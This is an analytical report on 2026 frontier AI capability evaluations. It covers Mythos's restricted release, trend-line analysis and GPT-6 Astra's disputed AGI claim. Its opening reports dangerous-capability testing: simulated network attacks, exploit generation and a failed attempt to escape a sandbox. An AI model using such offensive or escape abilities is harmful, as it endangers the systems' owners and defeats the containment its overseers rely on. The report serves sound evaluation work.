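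The model also had limits. An early version completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the simulation had no active defenders. It failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and fully updated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain programs.

### Two versions under one name

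Some skeptics argued that Mythos was hardly better than GPT-5.5, whose public release in the same month had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI traces part of the disagreement to two versions of Mythos. Some evaluators had tested a version from partway through the model's development, and its hacking ability was very close to GPT-5.5's. The version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger, so both sides could cite accurate results.

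Saturated benchmarks added to the confusion. Mythos solved every challenge Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems, in all ten attempts at each. Its lead over GPT-5.5 became clear only when harder tests such as ExploitGym came out. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore check the exact version and whether the test still has room for a better score.

### Why vulnerability discovery stayed unclear

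No unsaturated public benchmark measured whether a model could find unknown flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at reported flaws instead. Serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase looks like strong evidence of a leap in capability.

But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to Glasswing. Organizations that search much more code will find more flaws even with an unchanged tool. If discoveries rise in proportion to searching, 3.6 times as much searching would explain the whole increase in May (own calculation). Returns probably diminish, so searching would have had to grow by more than that, but nobody outside these organizations knows how much it grew.

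The curl library, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its developers had already audited the code heavily and scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos reported five problems, but only one was a real flaw, of low severity, and the other four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

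This result limits the claim but doesn't refute it. The earlier tools had already removed the easier flaws, so even a much better model might have had little left to find, and curl is only one project. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos equal to elite security researchers, though Mythos found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that the latest models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

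Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thinks Mythos's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Mythos's skill at exploitation helps with both, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. To measure any improvement in finding flaws, an evaluator would have to run Mythos and an older model on the same code with the same budget.

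### Was the restriction justified?

Anthropic did not need to settle the dispute about discovery before restricting Mythos. A better tool for exploiting flaws helps attackers who already know of one, and attackers can also learn of flaws by studying published patches, then target systems that haven't installed them. The evidence for a jump in exploit development was strong, so the main uncertainty was how much damage a public release would have caused.

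The restriction also turned out to be short. On 9 June, nine weeks later, Anthropic publicly released a somewhat stronger model as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Selected users could get the same model with fewer blocks as Claude Mythos 5. If a needless year of restriction does 1 unit of harm and a late response does 20, as assumed earlier, nine needless weeks do about 0.17. Acting would then have been worthwhile at any probability above about 1% (own calculation). Nobody knew in April that the restriction would be so brief, but the partners' access also reduced its harm.

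The best argument against the restriction is that later in April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was only about four months behind Mythos on Epoch AI's trend. From then on, withholding Mythos could prevent only attacks that GPT-5.5 couldn't help with. Even so, giving defenders the better tool for a few weeks was probably worth the delay.

### What the later models showed

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April and conceded that it trailed Mythos, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a trend line to eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error, while Mythos was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that pace (own calculation).

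Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos was above the trend because it was a larger model. If so, the move to a larger size was a one-off step. That was a reasonable reading, but Opus 4.7 couldn't show whether Mythos was speeding up research, because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for only 51 days when Opus 4.7 came out, probably too short a time to influence the new model much. Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May and was also on the old trend. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the company's best capabilities beyond those of Mythos Preview.

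Mythos 5 was a better test because it did set a new record. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was above the old line by about as much as Mythos Preview had been, and concluded that progress was continuing at a roughly constant rate. In July, Anthropic reported an AECI of 162.1 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 161.3 for Mythos 5.

The table compares these scores with two forecasts that start from Mythos Preview's 161 points (own calculation). One assumes a level shift followed by the old pace of 13.6 points a year, and the other assumes progress continued at the faster pace of 28.8 points a year.

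| | Mythos 5, 9 June | Opus 5, 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast after a level shift | 163.3 | 165.0 |
| Forecast at the faster pace | 166.0 | 169.5 |
| Anthropic's estimate | 161.3 | 162.1 |
| 95% interval | 157.3 to 165.4 | 158.0 to 167.3 |

Both estimates are closer to the level-shift forecast, and the faster forecast is outside both intervals. The comparison is rough because the starting score comes from a chart, Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds models, and its intervals may be too narrow. Still, an evaluator who looked at the public models in July had good reason to think that Mythos had been a single step.

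Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend, so the improvement was no longer confined to the Mythos line. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99 and Mythos 5 produced 132. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 for cybersecurity. Within four months of the restriction on Mythos, a similar ability had appeared in a general-purpose model, which Anthropic released with safeguards.

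On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and judged that the model's ability to speed up the company's research was "in line with current trends". But later that month, the company's own estimates showed that progress had sped up, and METR's higher estimate followed in November.

| Date in 2026 | New evidence | Best-supported verdict on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview is well above the old line | A real jump, but either a level shift or a slope change |
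| 16 April | Opus 4.7 is on the line | Probably a step limited to the larger model |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 is about as far above the line as Mythos Preview | A level shift |
| 24 July | Opus 5 is also above the line | A level shift that has spread to other models |
| Late September | Anthropic estimates progress at 1.5 times the old pace or more | Probably a slope change |
| 5 November | METR includes unreleased models and estimates 1.9 times | A slope change that began around October 2025 |

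The conclusion about what caused the acceleration changed less. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when much of the work on Mythos probably took place. That fits what Anthropic's researchers said in their interviews. But METR also thinks AI has since become the main cause.

Two of the three slope ratios that Anthropic published in April, 1.86 and 2.0, turned out to be close to METR's 1.9. But they depended on three or four scores, and the public models that followed seemed to contradict them until September. An evaluator who announced a lasting change of pace on 7 April would have been right, but without enough evidence.

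## A worked case: GPT-6 Astra and the claim of general intelligence, September 2026

Anthropic claimed a large jump for Mythos but did not claim to have built AGI. Five months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that GPT-6 Astra might mark the arrival of AGI. AGI is a level of ability, and a model exactly on trend could be the first to reach it, so an evaluator can't check this claim by measuring the slope of the capability trend.

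### What OpenAI and Brockman said

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing that day, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, by Siegler, cites a report that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's most intelligent but does not call it AGI.

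OpenAI has defined AGI in at least two ways. Its charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Information Age reports that the company has also defined it as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Neither definition comes with a test, and in his reported remarks Brockman relied mostly on the model's skill at using a computer instead. Astra can work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often faster than a person. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports Brockman's view that AGI came in bits and pieces, and that it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first.

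Computer use matters for the charter's definition because so much office work happens on a screen. But Astra's measured gain in computer use was moderate, and less dramatic than the evidence from puzzles. On OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test that gives partial credit, it scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan a solution. The non-profit ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished. The test therefore measures how efficiently a player learns the game as well as whether they complete it.

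ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. "Effort" in the table is the setting for how much the model reasons.

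| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness treats every model alike, so its score is the right one for judging whether Astra is better than a rival. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve the games, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve them under these conditions.

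OpenAI had been arguing for the other approach since July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored so low when it had solved open mathematical problems and finished a Pokémon game. After OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning between moves, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had passed the first level. Customers can use these settings, and a person playing the games doesn't forget their train of thought after every move.

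The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The harness matters a great deal, but the headline overstates its role. A comment under kibae's post *GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI's estimate that Sol would score only about 30% with OpenAI's harness, so the new model must account for much of the gain.

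The 99.9% is probably the more relevant score for judging what Astra can do, since the adapter supplies memory but no hints about the games. A widely shared comparison with Sol's 7.8% overstates the gain at 92 points, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The gain is still enormous when both models use the same harness, at 55 points on the Standard one and about 70 on OpenAI's if the company's estimate for Sol is right.

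The exact figure of 99.9% deserves less attention because it is the best result from six effort settings, and the lowest score was 96.7%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft sent to journalists had given 98.6%, and that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed such shifting figures to repeated testing in search of a peak score. ARC Prize's results suggest a simpler explanation for this change, because the model scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI also says it reports the best score at any effort.

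### What the puzzles show

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even after AI could solve the games. Because that prediction was wrong, the result is more informative than another record on a test that everyone expected models to master.

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in capability but is "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test. ARC-AGI-3 therefore works like a rule-out evaluation. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so a system that can't learn simple games as people do isn't AGI. But passing the test leaves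 open the possibility that the system can't learn many other things.

### Why the index stayed on trend

Astra also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, compared with 83.0% for Sol and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Yet its score on Epoch AI's general index, the ECI, was not unusual. Astra scored 167, and OpenAI's April model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 162. A gain of five points in 133 days is equivalent to 13.7 points a year, close to the trend of 14. Astra's score was also well within the range that Epoch AI had forecast for early September.

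The estimated pace depends on the starting model. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, a score of 162.5, which implies a pace of 19 points a year from that model to Astra. It gives Sol, released on 9 July, a score of 161.1, which implies about 39. Sol is a poor starting point because it did not set a record, so part of the gain from Sol to Astra only closed the gap to the earlier record. The scores are also uncertain by about 3 points in either direction. If Astra's score is as uncertain as the April model's and the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the pace from the April model to Astra runs from about 2 to 25 points a year (own calculation). Astra could therefore have departed from the trend without the scores showing it.

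Scores can leap on a few tests while the index rises by an ordinary amount, if other tests barely move. The table uses OpenAI's published scores, except for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which is from the Standard harness. The last column shows the rise in ECI that each pair of scores would imply by itself, using the ECI equation and the same invented slope of 0.15 per point as before (own calculation).

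| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Implied rise in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 20 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 12 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.5 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.1 |

The actual rise from Sol to Astra was about 6 points, far less than the first three rows imply and far more than the last two do.

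On real tests, scores rise with ability at different rates, and they may rise unusually fast on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A modest improvement in working out the rules could therefore turn many failures into nearly perfect games.

FrontierMath has a different weakness. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is about four of the tier's 43 problems, and missing one more would have cut the implied rise from 14 points to under 10. OpenAI can also see most of the benchmark's problems, so new mathematics is better evidence of Astra's ability. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 240 apart, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped reduce that bound to 186. OpenAI has published the proof, so specialists can check it.

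### Whether the index could hide a real change

An index that combines many tests can easily hide a breakthrough in one ability. Suppose the index is the simple average of 20 tests, and a new model gains 5 points on 19 of them and 20 points on the only one that requires learning an unfamiliar game. The index rises by 5.75 points, compared with 5 if the model had gained 5 points on every test. That difference would be too small to distinguish from measurement error. The ECI isn't a simple average, but it also describes each model with a single number.

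So the index can't refute ARC Prize's claim of a step change in learning new environments. To check that claim, an evaluator needs several other tests of the same ability, preferably with unpublished games of quite different kinds.

The index is better evidence against a sudden leap in general ability. If Astra had become much better at almost everything, it should have gained on most tests, including those for software engineering and the life sciences, and the ECI should have risen faster. This doesn't settle whether Astra has reached AGI, since a model could reach that level gradually.

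### Those who accept the claim

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, and Huang had already said before Astra came out that AI had reached AGI. R&D World reports that his working definition then was an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His post is weak evidence about Astra because he would probably have said much the same without it.

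Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes a better argument, that critics keep moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. Most people can't prove new theorems or run a large company, but nobody denies that they have general intelligence. This is a fair objection to some of the critics' proposed tests. But lowering the standard from brilliant to competent makes breadth more important, because a barely competent general intelligence still has to be competent at nearly everything.

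The evidence on breadth is mixed. Live Science reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. On OpenAI's own long-document test, however, Astra scored 96% to 100%, higher than Sol. Results that depend so much on the choice of test are a poor basis for declaring Astra competent in every area, though scoring below Sol doesn't show that it is worse than a person.

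### Those who reject it

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours that he had given "no evidence and no definitions". That was true of Huang's three-word post, but it doesn't show that Astra falls short. Marcus was more favorable about the model itself. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as calling it pretty impressive and citing reports of "a genuine advance". He felt vindicated because Astra builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he has long recommended. ARC Prize had found that the model's notes recorded each game as compact logical rules in a shorthand it invented.

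Months before Astra, Marcus, Quattrociocchi and a third colleague had made the general case that models can score well by recognizing familiar patterns and still fail when conditions change. ARC-AGI-3 answers part of this objection, because its games are designed to be unfamiliar. But the three also want models to show reliable judgement. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, the models often reached the same verdicts as people but remained confident where the evidence was thin, while people were more cautious.

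Astra is better than Sol in this respect, but the problem remains. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra. This rate is roughly how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. A professional who bluffed half the time when they didn't know the answer would be hard to trust with unsupervised work.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Others can check this prediction, but he gave no examples, so for now it is only a reasonable expectation.

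### Those who think the term can't decide it

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, doesn't think the public evidence shows that Astra is AGI. Her reason is that there is no stable definition to judge it against, and she asks which humans a model must be smarter than, at what, and with what tools. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but he also thinks it is "sort of" here. Walsh agrees with Altman's description but suspects that the term still helps OpenAI raise money.

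Johnson is right that the question has no answer unless the word is defined. But we can still test whether Astra meets a particular definition, and the answer differs between definitions.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown |
| Generally smarter than humans (OpenAI) | Untestable until someone names the people and the tasks |
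| Can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Shown only for small puzzle games |
| Can create an app briefly worth a billion dollars (Huang) | Already met before Astra, according to Huang |

The charter's definition is the most useful of these because it concerns results that an evaluator could measure. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multistep business tasks, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. These scores don't show how well people would do, so they can't prove that Astra is worse. Live Science reported that Astra ranked well below Sol's earlier position on GDPval-AA v2, which covers workplace tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI's own figures through July, which mostly predate Astra, show 80% success on real research tasks that take 15 minutes. That is also far short of a system that could replace most workers. Brockman would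 need a comparison with professionals in most occupations, which OpenAI did not provide.

### The expert panel and the Microsoft contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on how OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the terms from 2019, when Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI" technology. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. That threshold was easier to measure than intelligence but had little to do with it, since a narrow product could earn that much.

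In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any AGI declaration it made. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI, and the panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration.

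The panel no longer seems to have any role. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced amended terms that mention neither AGI nor a panel. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive license until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and *Openai microsoft renegotiate contract* by TechYes says the panel no longer exists. The full contract isn't public, so this conclusion relies on the companies' summary and others' interpretations of it.

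No public evidence shows that OpenAI formally declared AGI during the panel's six months, so the panel probably never had anything to verify. By the time Brockman spoke in September, the clause had been gone for more than four months, so his statement apparently had no effect on Microsoft's rights and triggered no outside check. OpenAI therefore had one less reason to exaggerate, but it still had others, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

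### Independent tests after the launch

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. On the edition that OpenAI cited at launch, Astra scored 61.2, Sol scored 60.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. On a newer edition a few days later, Astra scored 53, level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points above Sol. Neither edition put Astra clearly ahead of its best rival, but people could cite the index to argue either that OpenAI had made no progress over Sol or that it had made a good deal.

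Astra's clearest advantage on the newer edition was efficiency. It matched Fable 5.1's score using 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with Fable's 78,000. This could make long projects cheaper and faster, but it doesn't show that Astra can do a wider range of work.

A later page, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 57 and says that OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra. A change in the tests could have caused the rise from 53 to 57, so the rise doesn't by itself show that Astra improved. A higher average also can't establish generality, because the gain can come entirely from subjects in which the model was already strong. A better way to test Brockman's claim would be to look for the simple tasks that Walsh expects Astra to fail and check whether GPT-6.2 fails them too.
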